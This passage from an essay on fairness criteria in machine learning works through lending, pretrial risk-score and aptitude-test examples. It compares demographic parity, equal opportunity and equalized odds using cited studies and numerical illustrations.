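| Equal opportunity | Separate cut-offs that approve the same share of each group's non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two cut-offs for each group, with a lottery for people between them, so that non-defaulters have equal chances across groups and so do defaulters | 80.2% |
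| Demographic parity | Separate cut-offs that approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Demographic parity costs the lender about 30% of its maximum profit, more than four times as much as equal opportunity. Equalized odds also reduces profit, because it requires the lender to classify every group as inaccurately as the group whose defaults are hardest to predict. The lender therefore can't benefit from the scores being more accurate for white borrowers than for the other groups.

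Race-blind lending costs the lender almost nothing, but black borrowers who wouldn't default are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who wouldn't default, as they are under the maximum-profit rule. Under demographic parity, black non-defaulters qualify more easily than the others. Equal opportunity gives non-defaulters in all four groups the same chance of qualifying, but it also makes loans easier to get for minority borrowers who will default. Equalized odds also gives defaulters in every group the same chance, but it makes the lender more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

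The reversal under demographic parity occurs because equal approval rates exclude some good borrowers from the group that has more of them. When a bank with perfect knowledge approves 60% of both groups in the earlier example, all 60 good borrowers in group B get loans, but only 60 of the 80 in group A do. The other 20 can complain that they would have repaid and that the bank would have approved them if they had belonged to group B. Equal opportunity is meant to prevent this kind of complaint.

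The study's prices also determine which mistakes this bank would choose. If a repaid loan earns $18 and a default loses $82, lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 82%. With 100 applicants in each group, the bank could equalize approval rates by refusing 20 good borrowers in group A, which costs $360, or by lending to 20 defaulters in group B, which costs $1,640. It would therefore approve 60% of both groups. Its profit would fall by a seventh, from $2,520 to $2,160, and 20 people in group A would lose their loans without anyone in group B gaining anything.

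The choice changes if group B is small. Suppose it has 100 applicants and group A has 900. Lowering group A's approval rate to 60% would mean refusing 180 good borrowers, at a cost of $3,240. Raising group B's rate to 80% would cost only $1,640, from loans to 20 people who will default, so the bank would approve 80% of both groups. At these costs per loan, the bank would switch to this option when group B makes up less than 18% of applicants.

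Parity does not help a creditworthy person in group B in either version, because a bank with perfect knowledge had already approved them all. Real scores are much less accurate, so lowering a group's cut-off lets in people who will repay as well as people who won't. This is how black non-defaulters could gain in the study. The case for parity is therefore stronger where prediction is poor, and weakest with the perfect predictor that Hardt and colleagues use as an example against it.

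A lender has to choose between fairness criteria, because Bargh and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, only decisions no better than a lottery satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. With equal-sized groups and an average repayment rate of 70%, a lottery would lose this bank an average of $12 per loan, so its best policy under both criteria would be to lend to nobody.

The profit figures are best read as an illustration. They are based on scores from 2003 and a lender that can only approve or refuse, though many lenders can also charge a higher rate or offer a smaller loan. The measure of default covers any account a person has. At the same score of 620, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. The profit shares also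 depend on the break-even point, and they apply to exact parity among four groups. These limits don't affect the logical conflict, but they make 30% an unreliable estimate of what parity would cost lenders today.

### What the loans do to borrowers

A default also harms the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether fairness rules still benefit the group they favour once this harm is counted. In their model, people with the same credit score have the same chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. Repaying a loan raises a person's score, defaulting lowers it, and people who don't get a loan see no change on average. The bank maximises its profit, subject to whichever fairness rule applies. They judge each rule by the change in the disadvantaged group's average score.

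In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 60% chance and 30 have a 40% chance. Repayment adds 50 points to a person's credit score and default takes off 100, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank needs an 82% chance of repayment to break even, so it would lend only to the first 20 people if no rule applied. If it approves more people, it starts with those most likely to repay.

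| Approval rate in the group | Chance of repayment for the last people approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +7.0 |
| 40% | 75% | +9.5 |
| 65% | 60% | +7.0 |
| About 86% | 40% | 0 |
| 100% | 40% | −5.5 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. The group does best at an approval rate of 40%, because the second 20 people are unprofitable for the bank but likely enough to repay that a loan helps them. If demographic parity raises the approval rate from 20% to anywhere below 65%, the group does better than it would without the rule. Between 65% and about 86%, it still improves, but by less than it would without the rule. At about 86%, the gains and losses cancel and the average score doesn't change. Above that, the group is worse off than if nobody in it had borrowed.

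This pattern depends on the assumption that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. Any loan the bank expects to profit from then also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that a bank can lose the whole amount it lends but gains only the interest. If the assumption holds, a bank that simply seeks profit never lowers a group's average score, although it may raise the average less than a more generous policy would.

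Where demographic parity puts a group on the curve depends on the other group. The bank picks the common approval rate at which the profit on one more loan in one group balances the loss in the other, with each group weighted by its size. If the bank breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment, the chances for the last people approved in the two groups must therefore average 82%, using the same weights. Suppose the last person approved in group A has an 84% chance of repaying. If the groups are equally large, the last person approved in group B has an 80% chance, so the loan raises that person's expected score and the bank nearly breaks even on it. If group B is a tenth of the population, that person has only a 64% chance, and the loan lowers their expected score because the chance is below two-thirds.

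Small groups are therefore most at risk of harm. A bank will accept large losses per loan in a small group to avoid turning away many profitable customers in a large one. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity harms the smaller group whenever that group is small enough, if the larger group's usual approval rate would be harmful for it. They also give conditions under which demographic parity helps a group of intermediate size.

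Equal opportunity can also help, stall or harm, and neither criterion is better in every case. If the two groups' scores have the same spread and differ only in their average, equal opportunity tends to be the safer choice because it requires fewer loans to the disadvantaged group. But it can also make the bank lend less to that group than it would with no rule. This happens when scores within the group vary so widely that its good borrowers were already more likely to be approved than the other group's. Demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower approval rate.

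The model leaves out several things that would favour more lending. It assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm on average, although it can prevent someone from buying a house or starting a business. It also covers only one round of loans. If a bank systematically underestimates a group's scores, it lends too little to that group, so a rule that raises lending is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues count the possibility of such errors in favour of fairness criteria.

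They also propose a more direct approach, in which a lender accepts a limited loss of profit and chooses the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most. In the invented group that rate would be 40%, if the bank could afford it. With the earlier prices, its profit on this group would fall from $160 to $20. The proposal doesn't refer to the other group's approval rate, which seems right if the aim is to benefit borrowers, but it requires a reliable estimate of what a loan does to people at each score, which is much harder for a regulator to get than a count of approvals.

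### When parity raises qualifications

Later models follow borrowers through many rounds, and some give results more favorable to demographic parity. The models differ mainly in what happens to people who get a loan only because of the rule. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models each person as either qualified or unqualified in each round. The lender can't see this directly and relies on a score. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on their current qualification, their group and the lender's decision.

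A loan may help the borrower become or stay qualified by providing resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may remove the incentive to do so, which they call "lack of motivation".

The choice between these assumptions has a large effect. Suppose an unqualified person has a 10% chance of becoming qualified after a refusal and a 30% chance after a loan, while a qualified person has a 70% chance of staying qualified after a refusal and a 90% chance after a loan. If the lender approves 50% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people, the share of qualified people eventually settles at 37.5%. If it approves 80% and 30%, the share settles at about 53%. If the effects of a loan and a refusal are swapped, the stricter policy leads to about 58% and the more generous one to 48%.

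Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for demographic parity. If equally qualified people in both groups have the same distribution of scores, and the groups differ only in how people respond to decisions, demographic parity narrows the long-run gap in qualifications or leaves it unchanged when the leg-up effect dominates, and widens it or leaves it unchanged when lack of motivation dominates. Equal opportunity works in the same direction in both cases, and the less qualified group remains less qualified.

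The outcome is less predictable if the scores are skewed. In one case, the qualified people in both groups have similar scores, but the unqualified people in group B score lower than those in group A. If loans help the people who receive them and good loans are profitable enough, equal opportunity narrows the gap between the groups. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may overshoot and leave group A behind. If the two groups would have become equally qualified without any rule, imposing either criterion on skewed scores makes them unequally qualified.

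Zhang and colleagues ran their model on the 2003 credit scores of white and black borrowers, assuming a leg-up effect. If people in the two groups responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates, and it generally produced more equality than equal opportunity did. If black borrowers had a lower chance of becoming or staying qualified, the gap grew. Only the starting scores come from real people. Zhang and colleagues assumed the responses to loans, and they warn that such responses are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion.

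The results differ from those of Liu and colleagues mainly because they start from a different view of lending. The leg-up condition requires that a loan improve the prospects even of someone who is currently unqualified, whereas in the earlier model a loan to someone who will probably default damages that person's prospects. The condition seems more plausible for a job with training, or for a small loan that comes with advice, than for an ordinary loan to a person who can't afford the payments. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and good leadership improved repayment. They also prove that raising people's chances of becoming or staying qualified, after either a loan or a refusal, raises the long-run share of qualified people. A lender that must increase approvals could therefore do more good by also supporting the new borrowers.

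Parity can also work as a temporary measure that changes the incentives or opportunities that produced the gap. Liu and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Hu and Chen in which employers obey demographic parity in a temporary labour market, and this leads to lasting equality in the permanent one. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions’ Policies and Population Qualifications*, found that pressure towards parity could also prevent groups from becoming equal when they otherwise would have, though they identified conditions that avoid this. The long-run argument for parity is therefore a prediction about a particular market, and approval rates alone are not enough to test it.

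### Whether lost accuracy counts against the rule

Foulds and Pan accept the objection that strict parity reduces accuracy, and say that it does so "by design". People who impose parity usually assume that unfair treatment, in society or in data collection, caused most of the disparity. If so, a model that reproduced the data perfectly would also reproduce the unfairness.

They also separate the statistical task of predicting who will repay from the economic task of deciding who gets a loan. Accuracy is the right standard for the prediction, but the decision can consider other things, including equality, even when the prediction is perfect. This is a good reply to the claim that a decision is fair simply because it matches the outcome. It doesn't show that equality should outweigh the interests of the 20 good borrowers whom the bank refuses.

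Foulds and Pan argue for equality by imagining a parent with one toy and two children who have behaved about equally well. Sharing the toy seems fairer than giving it to the child who behaved slightly better. They also recall a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson about a runner who has raced in shackles and fallen forty yards behind. Removing the shackles doesn't make the race fair, because the other runner keeps the lead. Both comparisons are more persuasive for goods that help whoever receives them. A loan has to be repaid, and a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than before. For this reason, the results of Liu and colleagues are harder for a defender of parity to answer than the objection that lenders lose profits.

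Lost profit alone is a weak objection to demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity even though it costs the lender 7% of its maximum profit, and they count it as an advantage that the lender bears the cost of poor predictions, since it then has a reason to improve them. A defender of parity can equally say that borrowers' access to credit matters as well as profit. The better objection concerns incentives. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would lose no profit under equal opportunity, but under demographic parity the bank in the example would still lose a seventh of its profit.

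A further reply is that repayment isn't a fixed trait of the borrower. It depends partly on the terms of the loan. The monthly payment on $10,000 over three years is about $300 at an annual interest rate of 5% and about $372 at 20%. Someone who can spare $320 a month will repay the first loan and default on the second. If lenders charged one group more in the past, that group will have more defaults on its record, even if its members were just as careful with money. The credit-score study is open to this problem because it counts late payment on any account, including debts whose terms earlier lenders had set. (The records may also be wrong about who defaulted, as Makhlouf and colleagues have in mind when they recommend demographic parity for untrustworthy labels.)

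This weakens the claim that a perfect predictor is beyond criticism, since its predictions would include defaults caused by bad terms. But it is a more direct argument for better terms than for equal approval rates. If the new loan also costs 20%, the person with $320 a month will still default on it, and approving more people like them would not help them. If the bank offers 5%, the repayment gap may shrink, which would reduce the conflict between parity and accuracy.

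Räz reviewed both this objection and the loophole, and judged the case against demographic parity rather weak. He treats the rule as one of several fairness considerations to be balanced, so a conflict with accuracy is unsurprising and doesn't refute it, just as a conflict between honesty and kindness doesn't refute either. This is a fair answer to the claim that parity has no value, but it is less helpful for deciding how much accuracy to give up. The amount matters in lending because mistakes harm borrowers as well as banks.

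Foulds and Pan consider strict parity inappropriate where it would cause an unacceptably large loss of accuracy, and recommend a softer constraint or a penalty on the gap instead. They expect that this can often improve parity substantially with little loss of accuracy, which agrees with the census experiment, where closing most of the gap reduced accuracy only slightly.

Montaseri and Gohari show that the form of the penalty affects how far a bank narrows the gap in approval rates. Suppose a regulator fines the bank in proportion to the gap. The bank compares the fine with the cost of the cheapest way to narrow the gap, which is to refuse a good customer in the better-off group or accept a bad risk in the other. If the fine is lower than that cost, the bank pays it and changes nothing. If the fine is high enough, the bank closes the gap completely. In the example with equal groups and perfect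 knowledge, the bank never closes only part of the gap, because every step towards parity costs the same $18. If the fine instead rises with the square of the gap, it falls to almost nothing when the gap is small, so the bank narrows the gap but never quite closes it. This may be the better design for a lender whose last few steps towards parity are the most harmful.

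## Criminal risk scores: when the records themselves may be biased

A bank's accounts show whether a borrower has missed a payment, so its record of defaults usually matches what it wants to predict closely. Courts usually lack such direct records. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial wants to know whether that person would commit a crime, but the data usually contain only new arrests or convictions. Someone whose offence is never reported or solved looks the same in the data as someone who committed none. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this error label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

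Here, a positive decision means that a tool flags someone as high risk or a judge detains them, so a high selection rate is bad for a group. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.

### The same records, two different truths

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants from each of two groups, and 30 in each group reoffend. The police catch 50% of the reoffenders in group A and 80% of those in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person.

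| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 30 | 30 |
| Arrested again | 15 | 24 |
| **True base rate** | 30% | 30% |
| **Base rate in the records** | 15% | 24% |

A tool that predicted new arrests perfectly would flag 15 people in group A and 24 in group B. It would make no mistakes when judged against the arrest records, but it would miss 15 reoffenders in group A and 6 in group B, so its true positive rates for reoffending would be 50% and 80%.

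A tool that flagged exactly the 30 reoffenders in each group would satisfy demographic parity and make no mistakes. The records would nevertheless show 21 false positives, 15 of them in group A, for a false positive rate of about 18% in group A and 8% in group B. An auditor who trusted the records would conclude that a perfect tool was biased against group A. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error would also apply, but only to errors measured against the records.

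Label bias also distorts the risk scores that real tools produce. Suppose every reoffender has a 50% chance of being caught in group A and an 80% chance in group B. Someone in group A with a 40% chance of reoffending then has a 20% chance of a new arrest, and someone in group B gets the same score with only a 25% chance of reoffending. A common cut-off on the arrest score therefore holds group B to a stricter standard. Equal selection rates fully correct this if true risk has the same distribution in both groups.

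If the police instead catch 60% of reoffenders in both groups, the same records imply true base rates of 25% and 40%. Demographic parity then forces even a perfectly informed court to misclassify people, as it did the bank. If the court flags 25 people in each group, it misses 15 reoffenders in group B. If it flags 40 in each, it wrongly flags 15 people in group A who would not reoffend.

The arrest records would be the same in both situations. Group A could even have the higher true reoffending rate. If the police caught 30% of reoffenders in group A and 80% in group B, the same records would mean that 50% of group A and 30% of group B had reoffended. Anyone who defends demographic parity because the records are biased must therefore show that the bias explains the gap, or assume that the groups are alike, an assumption known in this literature as "We're All Equal".

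### How closely arrests follow offending

Criminologists test for this bias by comparing arrests with independent information about who commits crimes, such as victims' descriptions of their attackers and confidential surveys in which people report their own offences. If a group makes up a much larger share of arrests than of offenders in these sources, policing is a likely reason.

Whether arrest records are biased seems to depend on the offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), who note that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is in line with both victims' reports and self-reported offending. They also cite D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003), who found that white offenders were somewhat more likely than black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. By contrast, Ramchand and colleagues (2006) found that black and Hispanic people who commit drug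 offences are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offences.

This difference is plausible, because a robbery has a victim who can call the police, while drug arrests depend much more on where officers look. Lum and Isaac (2016) describe how the problem can reinforce itself when police send patrols wherever past records show the most crime. The patrols record more offences there, which seems to justify sending them back.

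Corbett-Davies and Goel report the direction of these differences but not their size. The comparisons are also limited because victims can describe only offenders they saw, and people may not admit to serious crimes. Still, the evidence supports the common practice of predicting arrests for violent crime rather than arrests for any crime. Many existing tools instead count any new offence, including drug crimes.

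Biased arrests can also distort a tool's inputs. Suppose the police detect one in 40 drug sales by white dealers and one in 20 by black dealers. Two past arrests then suggest about 80 sales for a white defendant but only 40 for a black one. If the outcome the tool predicts is measured reliably, Corbett-Davies and Goel propose giving the tool each defendant's race, so it can learn to put less weight on a black defendant's drug arrests. This doesn't work if the outcome is another drug arrest, because the same bias affects both the past arrests and the outcome.

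Policing also affects who becomes a defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly by black people, and courts that release these low-risk defendants before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls, although the policy has arguably harmed black people. The selection rate, here the share of defendants detained, can fall in the same way. If a court detains 40 out of 100 black defendants, arresting and releasing another 122 low-risk people would lower the rate to 18%, although the same 40 people would still be detained. Equal detention rates between groups can therefore result from more aggressive policing of one group.

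### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the public argument about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. As Tolan (2018) recounts in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had classified 42% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that its scores were calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found the same in the Broward data, where 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

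Both sides had their numbers right. Several researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool can't have both properties when base rates differ. Neither side was asking for demographic parity, and both counted new arrests as reoffending. If the police catch offenders at different rates in the two groups, a score calibrated for arrests will be miscalibrated for actual crimes.

Calibration can also hide discrimination that selection rates would reveal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk above 30%. In both the black and white groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. The court's tool sorts black defendants into people with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but it uses no individual information about white defendants and gives them all 20%. Suppose 20 out of 100 black defendants fall into the highest category. Every score is calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone,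 yet the court detains 20% of black defendants and no white defendants. Because the base rates are equal, a complaint based on demographic parity would be justified.

### Men and women

Critics of demographic parity often use sex rather than race as their example because recorded crime differs so much between men and women. Varley and Belle (2019), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, point out that women make up less than 10% of prisoners in the United Kingdom. They argue that requiring a system to predict future crime equally often for both sexes would unfairly penalise women.

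Suppose a court has 800 male defendants, of whom 30% would reoffend, and 200 female defendants, of whom 10% would. A perfect tool flags 240 men and 20 women. To flag both groups at the same rate, the court could flag 30% of the women, including 40 who would not reoffend. Or it could flag only 10% of the men and miss 160 reoffenders. The court would prefer flagging more women if it considered the two kinds of mistake equally bad, or a missed reoffender worse.

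A tool can be too harsh on women even without such a rule. COMPAS scores don't take sex into account, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among people in Broward County with a score of seven, less than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016 on the grounds that it makes the estimates more accurate.

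Arrest records might also exaggerate the difference between men and women. If the police arrested women a sixth less often than men for the same conduct, a true reoffending rate of 60% among women would appear as 50%, which is roughly the gap between the sexes at a risk score of seven. Only a much larger distortion could explain the difference in prison numbers. Unless someone can show a distortion of that size, the difference between men and women is a strong objection to using demographic parity for detention.

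### What equal detention rates would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what is lost by requiring demographic parity between black and white defendants. They weigh the crimes that detention prevents against the social harm of locking people up. If c is the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes, then detaining a person with risk p produces an expected gain of p − c, which is worthwhile only if p is greater than c. When c is the same for everybody, the best rule is one cut-off for all defendants. The best rule that satisfies demographic parity detains the same proportion of each group, choosing the riskiest members, which usually requires a different cut-off for each group.

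The researchers tested these rules on 3,377 defendants from the data ProPublica had collected. A defendant counted as a reoffender if the police arrested them for a violent crime within two years, not counting time in custody. Because COMPAS had not been designed specifically for Broward County, the researchers trained their own model, which did not use race. Given a random reoffender and a random non-reoffender, their model scored the reoffender higher 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

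Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, each time fitting the model and cut-offs on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest. "Low risk" in the table means the defendant would have gone free under the single cut-off.

| Rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
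|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | None | None (the baseline) |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |

The single cut-off prevents the most crime, but it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later recorded violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%.

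These rates imply that about 55% of the defendants were black. Out of 1,000 defendants, the single cut-off would detain about 218 black people and 82 white people. Demographic parity would change these numbers to about 164 and 136, so roughly 55 white defendants would be jailed in place of 55 black defendants with higher estimated risk.

The 9% increase in crime is easier to judge as a number of people. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants in the county for violent offences, or about 170 per 1,000 defendants overall. Since the 9% applies only to crimes by people the court releases, it amounts to at most about 15 additional violent reoffenders per 1,000 defendants. Their crimes would harm victims, but a reader who sees only the percentage may imagine a larger number of reoffenders.

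The estimate also assumes that a court must either detain people or release them without help or supervision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that a county could offer released defendants social services or supervise them outside jail. If this reduced reoffending, equal detention rates might lead to a smaller increase in crime than estimated.

Equal base rates might not remove the conflict. Suppose everyone in group A has a 20% risk of reoffending, while half of group B has a 5% risk and the other half has a 35% risk. The average risk is 20% in both groups, but a court that applied the same 25% cut-off to both would detain nobody in group A and half of group B. Detention rates can therefore differ because risk varies more widely in one group than in the other, even if both groups reoffend equally often.

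### Whether both groups could lose

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that demographic parity can make both groups worse off. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so the best cut-off is a 25% risk. In the Broward data, the least costly way to equalise detention rates is to lower the cut-off to 16% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two figures the other way round, but lowering the cut-off for black defendants would widen the gap, and the rest of the argument requires this order.)

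White defendants with risks between 16% and 25% then go to jail, although the crime this prevents doesn't justify jailing them. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% go free. These defendants benefit, but Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that their communities are worse off, because most violent crime is between people who know each other. By this reasoning, returning to a common cut-off of 25% would help both groups.

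The argument depends on detention doing equal harm in both communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining black defendants may do more social harm. If it does 24% more, the right cut-off for them is 31%, the same as under demographic parity. That would still give no reason to jail white defendants with a risk of 16%. A court that accepted this difference in harm should raise the cut-off for black defendants and leave the one for white defendants unchanged, which would detain fewer people without necessarily equalising detention rates.

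The claim is more convincing for medical screening. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) discuss a blood test for diabetes that every patient could have but is a nuisance for people without the disease. If diabetes is more common in one group, screening both groups at the same rate means testing too few people in that group, too many in the other, or both. Nobody gains from another patient's missed test, so there is no conflict between patients' interests that could justify the loss.

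They also prove a more general result about decisions with competing aims, such as admissions at a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. Common fairness criteria almost always lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another policy is better however the college weighs its aims. In their admissions example, several popular criteria produce a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than it could be.

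This doesn't refute demographic parity in general. A college that admits the same share of each group, choosing the best-prepared applicants from each, gets the best-prepared class possible for that mix of students. If minority applicants have lower scores, it can raise average preparation only by admitting fewer of them. The college may prefer a different balance, but no other policy would give it both a better-prepared class and more minority students. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues are more persuasive when they recommend choosing a policy by its consequences than when they suggest that formal criteria almost always fail.

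A defender of parity can reply that all the Broward estimates depend on the disputed labels, because the study counts arrests for violent crime, not the crimes themselves. If the records overstate the risk of black defendants, some of the white detainees rated low-risk may be just as dangerous as the black defendants released in their place, and parity would add less crime than the study estimates.

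The reply is correct in principle, but it justifies equal detention rates for violent crime only if the bias is large. For the true rates of violent reoffending to be equal, the police would have to be 1.75 times as likely to catch a black offender as a white one (21% divided by 12%). For cut-offs of 31% and 16% to represent the same true risk, the ratio would have to be about 1.9. Research on violent offences suggests little bias, or a small one in the opposite direction, though national findings may not hold in a single county. The reply is much stronger against tools that predict arrests of any kind, including drug arrests.

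### Why demographic parity and equalized odds conflict

Bargh and colleagues prove that when base rates differ, a tool can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its decisions carry no information about who will reoffend. Someone who is unsure about the records therefore can't require both as a precaution and still have a tool that helps predict reoffending.

They also reach this result from the other direction, by starting with demographic parity. If a tool flags a share q of a group with base rate p, a higher false positive rate F leaves less room for true positives. The possible combinations of F and the true positive rate T lie on a straight line:

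T = q/p − F × (1 − p)/p

Whatever the base rate, this line passes through the point where T and F both equal q, so the lines for two different base rates cross only there. In the second version of the arrest example, the base rates are 25% and 40%. If the tool flags 30% of each group, the line is T = 1.2 − 3F for group A and T = 0.75 − 1.5F for group B. They cross only where T and F are both 30%, which are the rates a lottery gives. The most accurate tool would flag all 25 reoffenders and five other people in group A, but only 30 of the 40 reoffenders in group B, so its true positive rates would be 100% and 75%.

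The proof applies to whichever base rates the auditor uses. In the first version of the arrest example, a tool that flags the 30 reoffenders in each group satisfies both criteria. An auditor who relied on the recorded rates of 15% and 24% would wrongly conclude that only a lottery could satisfy both.

Bargh and colleagues assume that the labels are objective, but warn that this may be unrealistic for records of past human decisions. They also say that demographic parity is irrelevant where only equal error rates matter, and give judicial decisions as a possible example. This is reasonable if the court knows who reoffended. With arrest records, the error rates are themselves uncertain, so researchers still compare selection rates. Bargh and colleagues mention a 2025 Dutch study that did this to examine whether minorities are overrepresented in the criminal justice system.

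### Learning from distorted records

A fairness rule usually makes a model fit its training data less well, but if the data are wrong, this may bring the model closer to the truth. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) work out when this happens. They consider two groups with equal true base rates, for which the best possible classifier is equally accurate. Only distorted data are available for one group, so the model has to satisfy the fairness rule on the distorted data.

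To see how a rule helps in the arrest example, suppose the police catch only 12 of the 30 reoffenders in group A and 24 of the 30 in group B. The tool can identify who will reoffend but cannot predict which of them will be caught.

| Tool | Recorded mistakes in group A | Recorded mistakes in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Flags the 30 reoffenders in group B only | 12 | 6 | 18 |
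| Flags the 30 reoffenders in both groups | 18 | 6 | 24 |

A tool designed only to minimise recorded mistakes will flag reoffenders in group B but not those in group A. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the tool would catch every recorded reoffender in one group and none in the other. Among the tools that satisfy equal opportunity, the one with the fewest recorded mistakes correctly flags all 30 reoffenders in both groups.

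Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity works in this way for two kinds of distortion. Under-representation means some people who should have a positive label are missing from the data, and mislabelling means they are present but labelled negative. If the distorted group makes up at most a third of the data and the best classifier is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, equal opportunity recovers that classifier however severe either distortion is, as long as some correct positive labels remain. Under these conditions, the other group's data are reliable and plentiful enough to outweigh the errors. The proof assumes unlimited data.

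They conclude that demographic parity is inadequate. In their example of under-representation, half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in group B are missing from the data, so only a third of the group B people in the data are qualified. A classifier that selects exactly the qualified people would therefore select 50% of group A and 33% of group B in the data, which violates demographic parity.

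If mislabelling is the only problem, Blum and Stangl's equations imply that demographic parity recovers the right classifier whenever their conditions for equal opportunity hold, although they say that demographic parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong. Changing a label doesn't remove anyone from the data or change their characteristics, so the right classifier still selects the same share of each group. In the arrest example, it flags 30% of both groups, and no other tool with equal selection rates makes fewer recorded mistakes.

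| Distortion in one group's data | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases are missing | Recovers the right classifier | Recovers it | Fails |
| Positive cases have the wrong label | Recovers it | Fails | Recovers it, contrary to Blum and Stangl |
| Both | Recovers it | Fails | Generally fails |

Equalized odds fails when the labels are wrong because a reoffender who was never caught looks like a false positive when a correct tool flags them. These cases are more common in the group with more undetected offences, so the recorded false positive rates differ between the groups.

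A simpler remedy is to give the positive cases in the distorted group more weight until both groups have the same recorded base rate. Blum and Stangl show that this works for either distortion alone but can fail when both occur together. Suppose 100 out of 400 people in the group have a positive outcome. If half of those 100 are mislabeled and two-thirds of the 300 negative cases are missing, the data contain 50 positive labels among 200 people. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing and the labeling errors remain.

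For arrest records, these results support demographic parity more than Blum and Stangl suggest, but they hold only if the groups' true base rates are equal. If 25% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend, demographic parity excludes the right tool. Equal opportunity still allows it if the tool identifies reoffenders perfectly, since it then catches every recorded reoffender in both groups. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma (2023) extends the proof for equal opportunity to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust and that the bias is not too severe. Equal opportunity is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows whether the groups' true base rates are equal.

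Blum and Stangl's model also assumes that every reoffender in a group has the same chance of being recorded, but that chance depends on where the police patrol. Suppose 15 of the 30 reoffenders in group A live in a heavily patrolled district, and the police catch 12 of them and none of the other 15. A tool that knows people's addresses will learn to treat only that district as dangerous. Under equal opportunity, the tool with the fewest recorded mistakes flags those 15 people in group A and all 30 reoffenders in group B, so a reoffender in group B is twice as likely to be flagged. Under demographic parity, the tool with the fewest recorded mistakes flags 15 reoffenders in each group. This treats the groups equally, but it misses 15 more reoffenders, and everyone it flags in group A still lives in the patrolled district.

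## The US Employment Service test: scores ranked within each racial group

In the 1980s, state employment offices used the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which covers reasoning, perception and manual skill, to choose which job seekers to refer to employers. Scores were only weakly related to job performance. Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half as far below. (In a bell-shaped distribution, a score one standard deviation above average is higher than about 84% of the group's scores.) Referring people in order of raw score would have shut most black applicants out of competitive jobs, so the Service ranked each applicant only against people in the same racial group.

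### From raw scores to percentiles

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. Suppose scores average 100 in group A and 80 in group B, and both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 20.

| Raw score | Percentile in group A | Percentile in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 84 |
| 120 | 84 | 98 |

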